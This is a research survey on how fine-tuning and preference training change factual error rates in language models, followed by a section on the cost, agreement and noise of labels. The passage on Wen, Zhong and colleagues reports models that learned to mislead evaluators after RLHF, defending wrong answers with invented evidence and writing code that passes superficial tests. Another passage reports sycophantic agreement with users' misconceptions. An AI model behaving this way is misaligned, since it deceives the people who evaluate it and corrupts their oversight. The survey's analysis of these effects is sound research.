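Wrong answers can also be part of the text the model learns to copy. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) joined a teacher model's wrong attempts to a prompt for reflection and then a correct solution, and ran ordinary SFT on the result. They included more errors for problems where the teacher's mistakes were frequent and varied, and used only the correct solution where the mistakes were uninformative. The resulting models beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on several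 mathematics benchmarks, especially on hard problems. SFT here also raises the probability of the wrong attempts, but always followed by their correction, so the model can learn from failures without a loss function that makes them less likely.

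## Studies that count factual errors in open-ended answers

A checker can mark a math solution by its result, which is a single number, but a biography or summary may contain dozens of claims that each need to be compared with a reliable source. Researchers have checked such answers with hired annotators, small language models that compare claims with a reference text, and large language models that rate a whole answer at once.

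The studies also count errors in different units, some by claim and others by answer. If a model's answers each make ten claims, and each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, the error rate is 5% by claim but about 40% by answer. Error rates are therefore comparable only within a study.

### InstructGPT made up more than its supervised version

When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, their contractors marked whether answers to closed-domain tasks contained made-up information. In these tasks, such as summarizing a document, the prompt contains everything the answer needs. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of answers and InstructGPT in 21%, which looks like a clear success for preference training.

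But InstructGPT had gone through two kinds of training, first SFT on answers written by people and then PPO. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company's announcement of the models, separates the two:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

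The two publications give different hallucination rates for InstructGPT without explanation, but both rates are more than twice the 7.8% that OpenAI reports for SFT alone. SFT removed most of the made-up information, and preference training brought some of it back. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, SFT did not help, but preference training doubled the score. Preference training can evidently reduce one kind of falsehood while increasing another.

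Length may explain part of the rise from 7.8% to 17.2%. The contractors marked whole answers, so a longer answer had more chances to include something made up. If the risk per sentence stayed the same, answers 2.3 times as long would explain the entire rise. PPO lengthened answers by about that factor in AlpacaFarm, though with a different model and prompts.

The labels are another possible cause. The contractors who ranked the training answers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness, and any two of them agreed only 73% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77% of the time. A reward model fitted to the training rankings gets no separate information about which answers were true.

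The instructions did ask contractors to consider truthfulness and to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that rewarding such answers taught the model to hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. The second answer is heavily hedged but still accepts a false premise. Cautious wording is easier to reward than accuracy, and a model can add it to false claims as well as true ones.

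People wrote the answers used for InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning, so its figures do not measure rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They do show that comparing the final model only with the untuned model can miss a loss during preference training.

### Preference training with reference passages

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which preference training reduced factual errors. The model answered ambiguous factual questions in a short paragraph, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. The starting model was T5-large, a small model from Google, after SFT on 1,000 human-written answers.

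The same group of annotators then gave two kinds of feedback on sampled answers. For ordinary preference training, they compared four answers to each question in pairs and picked the better one, considering every error they could find. For the alternative, they marked the errors in one answer and sorted them into three types:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent wording, judged for each part of a sentence
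- false or unverifiable statements, judged for each sentence
- missing information, judged for the whole answer

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type of error and ran PPO on the weighted sum of their scores. The first two models scored each segment of the answer +1 or −1, so the reward reflected where an error was as well as its type. The ordinary preference model gave one score at the end of the answer.

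Annotators marked the errors in each model's answers to 200 test questions. Preference training greatly reduced factual errors compared with SFT, but it increased irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The separate rewards did better than both on every type of error, although their advantage over SFT on irrelevance was small. The reward models' own verdicts on all 948 test questions show a similar pattern:

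| Training | Sentences without a factual error | Sentence parts without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 human-written answers | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.053 |
| SFT on all 3,853 human-written answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.044 |
| SFT on 1,000, then preference training | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.101 |
| SFT on 1,000, then separate rewards | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.139 |

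These verdicts are biased toward the model in the last row, because PPO trained it to score well on the same reward models. The annotators' counts do not have this bias.

One test question asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The SFT model wrote that Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926, which merges his two short terms into one. The preference-trained model gave both terms correctly, then added the years Meighen led the Conservative Party, which were not part of the question.

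The preference-trained model may have become more accurate partly by copying more from the passages. Copied sentences are accurate even when they are useless, so they lower the error rate per sentence. When Wu and colleagues put less weight on relevance in their own method, the answers became almost 50% longer and drew more on the passages. The share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant sentence parts fell from 64% to 43%. Ordinary preference training had similar but smaller effects.

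Unlike most people who provide preference labels, the annotators also had the passages and a human-written answer in front of them and were told to look for errors. Even so, the preference reward model correctly predicted only 57% of their choices on new pairs, compared with 71% for the completeness model on its own pairs. The model for factual errors classified 78% of sentences correctly.

### DPO on ordinary preference data

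*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) tested DPO on more typical data, using seven open models. The researchers took pairs of answers from a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, labelled partly by people and partly by models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual or not. To get more pairs with one factual and one false answer, the researchers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors. The final set contained 45,000 pairs.

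The researchers then trained each model in two ways. Standard DPO used the preference labels as they were. The factuality-aware version, F-DPO, swapped the labels whenever the preferred answer was false and the rejected one was factual. It also changed the loss so that pairs with only one factual answer had a stronger effect on training. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained models' answers from 0 to 10 on test prompts from the same collection, and the researchers counted any score below 5 as a hallucination.

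| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of five models and lowered that of two. The average across all seven was 22% both before and after training. The two that improved had started with the highest rates, and they may have improved because the preferred answers in the collection were more accurate than their own. On this evidence, preference training does not reliably reduce hallucination, and it tends to increase it in models that were already fairly accurate.

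On the main test, F-DPO beat standard DPO for all seven models and beat the starting model for all but Gemma-2-2B. Its gains were much smaller on AlpacaEval, whose 805 prompts came from a different source. Only four of the seven models hallucinated less on AlpacaEval than before training, and the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest gain on the main test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Standard DPO raised the rate for six of the seven models, by at most four percentage points.

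The scoring is the weakest part of the study. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may have learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini favours as well as more accurate ones. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but it also marked answers down for complying with harmful requests. When a model trained with standard DPO agreed to help break an agency's encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal and unethical, while the F-DPO model's refusal got 9. Some of the "hallucinations" in the table are therefore answers to harmful requests.

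### Why overall judgments let errors through

Chaduvula and colleagues illustrate the problem using a question about the capital of Australia. A judge may prefer a confident sentence that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the bare reply "Canberra". A judge who knows the capital won't make this mistake, but on less familiar subjects judges have to rely on how an answer sounds unless they look up the facts.

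Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how the way an answer sounds affects people's judgments of it. They asked people to score answers overall and to mark specific kinds of error. The overall scores reflected many aspects of quality but underweighted factual accuracy. The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively, and annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in the assertive answers. Asking people directly about accuracy therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because assertive wording affects those judgments too. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

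Agreement with the user has a similar effect. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed an existing set of human preference data and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In further tests, both people and preference-trained reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed the user's misconception over a correct answer. Labelers who share the misconception can hardly avoid this error.

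Training a model with RLHF can also make people less accurate at judging its answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people evaluate answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were not correct more often. Evaluators' rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote faulty code that still passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

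This undermines the judge-error formula's assumption that the judge's false-positive rate is fixed. Suppose evaluators at first approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so that their approval doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training raises their approval of wrong answers from 40% to 64%, approval multiplies those odds by only 1.25, so labels collected after such training are weaker evidence that an answer is right than labels collected before it.

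None of these weaknesses depends on PPO or DPO. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital names Canberra in 60% of its answers and Sydney in 40%, and judges prefer a confident Sydney answer to a plain Canberra one 70% of the time. If the developer samples two answers and keeps the preferred one, SFT on the kept answers raises the error rate from 40% to about 50%, without a reward model or training on rejected answers. If judges look up the capital but still choose wrongly 10% of the time, the same procedure lowers the error rate to about 21%.

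In a similar test on real answers, Sharma and colleagues sampled many answers and returned the one that a reward model built for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, scored highest. When they added a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, the selected answers were more truthful. The sampling and selection were the same both times, so the difference came from the scoring criterion. Rejection sampling with a holistic judge will therefore not filter out errors that the judge misses.

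### Copying answers chosen for accuracy

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system in which a 280-billion-parameter model answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers ran SFT on the model's own samples that passed both tests. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which people select the samples using two specific criteria instead of an overall preference.

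Raters judged answers from the system's best versions both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual search questions and 67% of a set of Reddit questions that call for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the rates rose to 90% and 80%. Besides SFT, the researchers used reinforcement learning, selection among many samples, and a reward model trained on human comparisons, so these rates do not measure the contribution of SFT alone.

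Asking for a quotation makes a rater's work easier, because the rater can read the evidence next to the claim. But the rater then checks whether the quotation supports the claim rather than whether the claim is true. A web page can support a false statement, and Menick and colleagues found that many well-supported answers on TruthfulQA were untrue.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared SFT on a model's own answers with SFT on answers from a model that could look things up in external documents. The second set of answers was more accurate, but training on it produced a less accurate model. The likely reason is that SFT teaches a general habit along with the particular facts. When a target answer contains details that the model has no knowledge of, training rewards the model for producing specific details whether or not it knows them, so it guesses when it gets a new question.

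Preference training can also increase hallucination. Lin and colleagues found a large increase when the winner in each pair came from the model given documents and the loser from the model being trained, even though the winners were more accurate. They reduced hallucination by fine-tuning a model on its own answers, selected for factual accuracy.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested the idea on three models with about seven billion parameters each, using biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. One version of each model was trained on Wikipedia text. For the others, the model wrote ten answers to each prompt, and a second model split them into single claims. A filter removed some claims, and another model joined the rest into a new answer for SFT. If the filter removed every claim, the target was a refusal. This is more precise than ordinary rejection sampling,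 which keeps or discards whole answers.

The study compared two main filters. An external filter kept the claims that a small fact-checking model classified as supported by Wikipedia. An internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the language model's internal activations. The researchers trained the probes on a separate set of subjects. For comparison, they also kept claims at random. They held the number of claims in each training answer roughly equal across the main conditions, because shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

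The fact-checking model and Wikipedia also supplied the final scores. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on biographies, the results were:

| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own answers, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

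Training on the model's own externally filtered claims beat training on Wikipedia in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 4 to 33 points. On plot summaries, training on Wikipedia made two of the three models less accurate than they were before. Training on internally filtered claims beat training on externally filtered ones in every combination, though by only 0.1 points in one. It did so even though the internally filtered data contained more false claims.

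These results fit the explanation that unfamiliar facts cause guessing. Another test in the same study is also consistent with it. The researchers applied the internal filter to the Wikipedia text, which removed true claims that the probe did not classify as true. Accuracy rose by 6 to 30 points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the filter removed every claim, leaving nothing to train on.

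The gain in accuracy came with shorter biographies and more refusals. Before training, a Mistral biography contained roughly 19 correct claims and 44 false ones. After training with the external filter, it contained about eight correct claims and three false ones, and the model refused more than a quarter of the requests. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false claim does. Random filtering alone produced 24 of the 40 points gained with the external filter, so much of the improvement came from writing less and refusing more. Reporting only the share of correct claims will therefore make a terse model look better than it is.

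Preference rankings can also be used to train for accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several answers from a model and ranked them by the share of their claims that matched a reference text, or by the model's own confidence in the claims. They then trained on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked answers with DPO, without human labels. At seven billion parameters, the resulting model's factual error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's model trained with human preferences. Llama-2-Chat was also trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests, so the two models differ in the criterion for ranking answers, who or what applied it, and the breadth of the training data. Still, the result shows that training on comparisons does not necessarily produce more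 errors than copying good answers.

### Is it the criterion or the training method?

If the criterion explains most of these differences, changing it while keeping the training method the same should change the error rate. Three of the studies allow this test, each with a different method.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO with the corrected labels but without the change to the loss, so that only the choice of winner differed. Hallucination fell in all five models they tested, by between two and six points. It fell from 8.0% to 3.6% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 23.8% to 17.6% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 30.2% to 28.0% in Qwen3-8B.

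Wu and colleagues tested PPO with each of their three reward models removed in turn. Without the reward for factual accuracy, the share of sentences free of factual errors on their development questions fell to 64%, below the 74% of the SFT model they had started from. Relevance improved because the model answered directly without consulting the passages. PPO therefore raised or lowered factual accuracy depending on whether the reward included it.

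The SFT comparison is between random claims and claims that passed the external filter in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*. Filtering for accuracy added 7 to 20 points in all nine combinations. So the criterion matters with each of the three methods, and no study here found that changing the training method could make up for a judge that ignores accuracy.

The training method may still matter once the criterion is right. In Qwen3-8B, correcting the labels lowered hallucination by two points, and changing the loss as well lowered it by another twenty. For a pair with one factual and one false answer, the F-DPO loss is

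$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \lambda\,]\big)$$

where $s$ is an answer's shift, as in ordinary DPO, and $\lambda$ is 100. Ordinary DPO eases off once the model clearly favours the winner. With this loss, training keeps pushing until the winner's shift exceeds the loser's by about 100, which is an enormous gap in probability. The extra pressure applies only to differences in factual accuracy, so the change affects both the criterion and the strength of training. It did not help every model. For Gemma-2-9B, corrected labels alone brought the rate to 6.4%, and adding the new loss left it at 6.8%.

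Chaduvula and colleagues also compared SFT with DPO under both criteria, using Qwen2.5-14B and the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. The score is the share of 500 questions on which the model gives the true answer a higher probability than any false answer. The untrained model scored 50.0%.

| Criterion for choosing answers | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 37.1% | 47.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 39.3% | 58.5% |

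The bottom right figure is for F-DPO. Choosing answers for accuracy raised the SFT score by two points and the DPO score by eleven, and DPO scored higher than SFT under both selection criteria. Taken at face value, this means that training on accurate answers helps little without false answers to contrast them with.

There are two reasons for caution. First, DPO trains a model to give one answer a higher probability than another, which is almost exactly what the multiple-choice test measures. When the models wrote their own answers, the order reversed. SFT on factual answers had the highest word overlap with the reference answers, scoring 0.383 against 0.306 for F-DPO. But a false answer can share most of its words with a true one, so this does not show that SFT was more accurate either. Second, if the SFT answers came from the public comparison data, other models wrote most of them, and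 training on answers with unfamiliar facts made models less accurate in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. SFT on Qwen's own factually correct answers might have done considerably better.

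## Studies of label cost, agreement and noise

The experiments above mostly took their labels as given, but a developer has to pay for them. A developer can spend the same budget on written answers, picks of the best answer, rankings, ratings or right-or-wrong marks. The value of each type of label depends on how informative it would be without annotator errors and on how often those errors occur.

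### How much a label can reveal

Information theory measures this in bits. A label with $m$ equally likely outcomes carries $\log_2 m$ bits, so a perfect comparison of two answers carries one. Suppose the model has written four answers to a prompt:

| Annotator's task | Possible outcomes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 4 | 2 bits |
| Name the best and the worst | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Mark each answer right or wrong | 16 | 4 bits |
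| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Rate each from 1 to 7 | 2,401 | 11.2 bits |

A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons but fewer than six bits of information, because the comparisons depend on one another. If A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C, so only 24 of the 64 ways to fill in the six comparisons form a consistent ranking.

Labels reach these limits only if every outcome is equally likely. Four right-or-wrong marks carry 3.5 bits when 30% of answers are right, but only 1.1 bits when 5% are right. Ratings also fall well short of their limit. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5 rated answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the answers scored above 4.

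Rankings and right-or-wrong marks record different information, a difference that the number of bits does not measure. A ranking does not establish whether even the top answer is correct. As Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF book, the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown. Right-or-wrong marks identify the correct answers but do not rank them against each other. If two of the four answers are right, the marks settle only four of the six comparisons.

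Training often uses less information than annotators provide. A ranking of four answers can carry 4.6 bits, and SFT on the top answer uses two of them. Tang and Feng (2025) report in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies score several answers but train only on the highest and the lowest. With four answers this loses one bit, but with nine it keeps only 6.2 of a possible 18.5. Tang and Feng's method trains directly on a choice of the best answer or on a ranking of the top few, and it beat pairwise methods on three open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

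A written answer doesn't fit in the table. It contains far more than five bits, though much of that information is wording. An annotator can also write a good answer that the model would never have sampled, which judging existing answers can't provide. But the annotator has to be able to write a good answer, and Lambert considers that far harder than telling a good answer from a bad one.

### From agreement to accuracy

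Researchers rarely know how often annotators are right, but they can measure how often two annotators agree. Suppose each picks the better of two answers with probability $q$. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's contractors agreed 73% of the time, which implies an accuracy of about 84%. A noisy comparison carries at most $1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$ bits, so the loss of information is larger than the error rate suggests:

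| Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 |

The conversion assumes that all comparisons have a right answer and are equally hard, that both annotators are equally accurate and better than chance, and that their errors are independent. If half the comparisons are obvious and annotators guess at random on the other half, they agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. The 84% is therefore an upper bound on accuracy when comparisons vary in difficulty. Where people have different tastes, there may be no right answer against which to measure accuracy.

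Shared errors do more damage, because they raise agreement while lowering accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes how people or AI judges who don't understand a piece of code may all judge it by its style instead. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured a similar bias on 30 pairs of answers that differed in formatting. Two people chose the version with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges chose it almost every time. The sample is small, but averaging over more such judges would not remove this bias.

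### Ratings against comparisons

A developer can ask annotators to rate each answer separately or to compare answers. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same answers and converted the ratings into preferences. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons on almost 60% of pairs, for both human annotators and GPT-3.5.

Most of that disagreement involved ties, where one answer won in one format but the pair tied in the other. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs for people and 9% for GPT-3.5. When both formats produced a winner, people's ratings and comparisons conflicted about a third of the time. Agreement among people who all made comparisons was not much better, at 63%, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. Ordinary noise could therefore explain much of the conflict between formats.

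The evaluation format affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those from an OpenAI model, using the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, while using the rating-trained one raised it to 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about equal. The advantage for whichever method matched the evaluation format also appeared when the researchers used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of best-of-64. A benchmark based on comparisons may therefore slightly favour models trained on comparisons, whatever the training algorithm.

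The two formats agreed much more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Annotators rated two answers on several qualities, then stated which they preferred and how strongly. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, partly because the same people gave both labels in one sitting and the researchers had removed outliers. Comparisons still picked up finer differences than ratings did, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

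Reward models trained on helpfulness ratings and on comparisons scored almost the same on a benchmark of answer pairs, 93.0 and 92.7 respectively. The comparison model was trained with more weight on strong preferences, and scored 91.5 without that weighting. Further training the ratings model on comparisons raised its score to 93.7. Ratings have a practical advantage for rejection sampling because a score of 4 means the same for every prompt, so a developer can set a minimum score and drop prompts with no answer that meets it. The scores of a Bradley–Terry model don't support this.

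Experts may also find comparing answers easier than scoring them. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate. The lawyers either compared two answers or scored one against a detailed list of criteria. Comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time and took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 54.2% and 4.7 minutes for scores.

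But the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to reverse the length order, they estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. If that share held for every comparison, the lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time without the effect of length. Longer legal work may be more thorough, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased toward length. The criteria may also have missed the qualities that the instructions varied, since answers of different quality got the same mark on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time.

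AI judges can be easier to mislead when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), adding distracting features that a judge favoured reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores. A model trained against such a judge can learn to add these features.

### Repeated labels and filtering

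Developers can buy several labels for each comparison and keep only the pairs on which annotators agree. Wang and colleagues collected three to five labels for most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped pairs where these still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. This raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.49 to 0.88. The same approach, with specialist annotators for science, programming and languages, gave a kappa of 0.89 on the 40,000 pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

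These high figures are weak evidence of accuracy, because the filter selects for agreement. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree. The raw 0.49 better indicates how hard the task was. Filtering also removed about 30% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, so each remaining pair required roughly four to seven labels.

Whether it is worth paying for several labels on the same comparison depends on the training method. If single labels are 84% accurate and errors are independent, a majority vote of three is 93% accurate and carries 0.64 bits of information. Three labels on three different comparisons carry 1.09 bits in total. A reward model can average out errors across many pairs, so it may do better with labels spread over more comparisons. SFT on the preferred answer trains the model to copy each wrongly chosen answer in full, which makes fewer, cleaner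 labels more attractive for SFT.

AI judges are also inconsistent when asked to repeat a ranking. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, changing only the order of the answers and of the explanations. Only 8.4% of top answers came top every time. Many of the answers were probably too close in quality for any judge to rank reliably.

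Devine then trained a model on the best and worst answers, using a method that combines SFT with a preference loss. Training on the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings matched or beat training on all of them in five of six languages. GPT-4 also supplied the evaluation scores, so a consistent bias in its judgments could have affected both the rankings and the scores. The filtering required ten rankings for every prompt kept, because each prompt was ranked five times and half the prompts were discarded.

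### Label prices

Lambert's chapter on synthetic data (Manning) gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. AI labels usually cost much less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a hate-speech label for a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents from a person and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites earlier work for typical costs of $1,000 or more per thousand human evaluations and $10 to $50 per thousand AI evaluations.

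The cost gap between human and model labels can nearly disappear when the model is expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that three crowdworker labels for one example cost £0.41. A label from GPT-5.2 Pro cost an estimated $0.36, while one from a self-hosted model cost at most a quarter of a cent.

Advertised prices for human labels can understate the cost of usable ones. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether "they" was singular or plural for 41 cents per example. The researchers paid everyone but used only the more reliable workers' answers, so each usable example cost 93 cents. The researchers chose not to give a cost for the AI labels, because API prices may not reflect the true cost of running the model.

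These tasks involve short texts and simple categories. AlpacaFarm paid 30 cents for a comparison of two whole answers, and experts charge far more. Yang and colleagues valued their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, which puts the median comparison at $4 to $32. Lambert describes a preference-data contract of about $500,000 as small, and expects buyers to discard much of the early batches.

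Reading takes up much of an annotator's time, so asking for more detail may add little. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, which turned one comparison into about ten training pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily and depend on the quality of the rewriting, so they don't contain ten times the information, but the marks did show where each answer went wrong and took only 36 more seconds.

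### Reusing labels on new answers

A reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons can score many new answers without further labels. Bansal and colleagues' best-of-64 test required scores for about 35,000 answers, none of which a person had labelled for training.

HelpSteer2-Preference shows how much this reuse can matter. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same set of about 7,000 comparisons in several ways. DPO learned from the labelled pairs, whereas PPO and REINFORCE learned from new answers scored by a reward model. Their version of REINFORCE is the RLOO method tested in *Back to Basics*, with four answers per prompt. AI judges scored both tests:

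| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| DPO, best of three variants on each test | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| REINFORCE | 57.6% | 85.0% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the reward model was also trained on the helpfulness ratings. PPO used the same reward model and gained much less than REINFORCE, so reusing the labels does not guarantee a large improvement. The study did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which could have used the same scores.

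Reuse saves labels, but the model still has to generate the answers. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on one takes about six. Sampling 16 answers therefore takes about five times as much arithmetic as training once on the best one. Scoring is faster than sampling because a reward model reads a whole answer in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about as long as generating a single token.

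Sampling answers can be much cheaper than collecting human comparisons. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens to each of 20,000 prompts come to 160 million tokens, which would cost $8 to $40 at the $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens that *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes for a self-hosted model. One human comparison per prompt would cost $6,000 at AlpacaFarm's price. Longer answers cost more to sample, and reasoning traces of 20,000 tokens would raise the sampling cost to between $320 and $1,600. Taking more samples also has diminishing returns, since going from 16 to 64 quadruples the cost but raises the ideal win rate over the starting model only from 94% to 98%.

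### Using comparisons to repair the training targets

Noisy labels affect fine-tuning on selected answers differently from training on preference rankings. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training in which both the SFT demonstrations and the later comparisons are unreliable, which can occur when a task is too hard for its human supervisors.

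They simulated weak supervisors with small language models. A small model learned from correct answers to half the training questions, then wrote imperfect demonstrations for the other half. A second small model learned to choose the better of two answers. A larger model was the student, trained by SFT on the demonstrations. The tests covered three tasks:

- GSM8K mathematics, with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor for a 7-billion-parameter student, and a 7-billion one for a 70-billion one
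- database queries in the language SQL, scored by running them, with a 2-billion supervisor for a 70-billion student
- ordinary instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse, scored by GPT-4o, with a 2-billion supervisor for a 7-billion student

In every setting, the SFT student outperformed its supervisor but did worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations. Several rounds of DPO on the unreliable comparisons then improved the student little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

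Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half by SFT.
3. Have each model answer the questions in the half it did not train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorized mistakes.
4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the current demonstration. Where the supervisor prefers the new one, swap it in, up to 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the most confident choices.
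5. Train the original pretrained model from scratch on the updated dataset.

This closely resembles expert iteration, with one new sample competing against an existing target. It copies winners and never trains on losers. ILR beat DPO in all four settings. For the smaller mathematics student, Ye and colleagues report accuracy by round:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
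| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on new answers paired with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO with a loss designed for noisy labels | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The second row is the most informative control because it uses the same kind of pairs as ILR. The comparisons evidently contained useful information that DPO did not turn into higher accuracy. They were also necessary, since replacing demonstrations with new answers without asking the supervisor made the student worse on every task.

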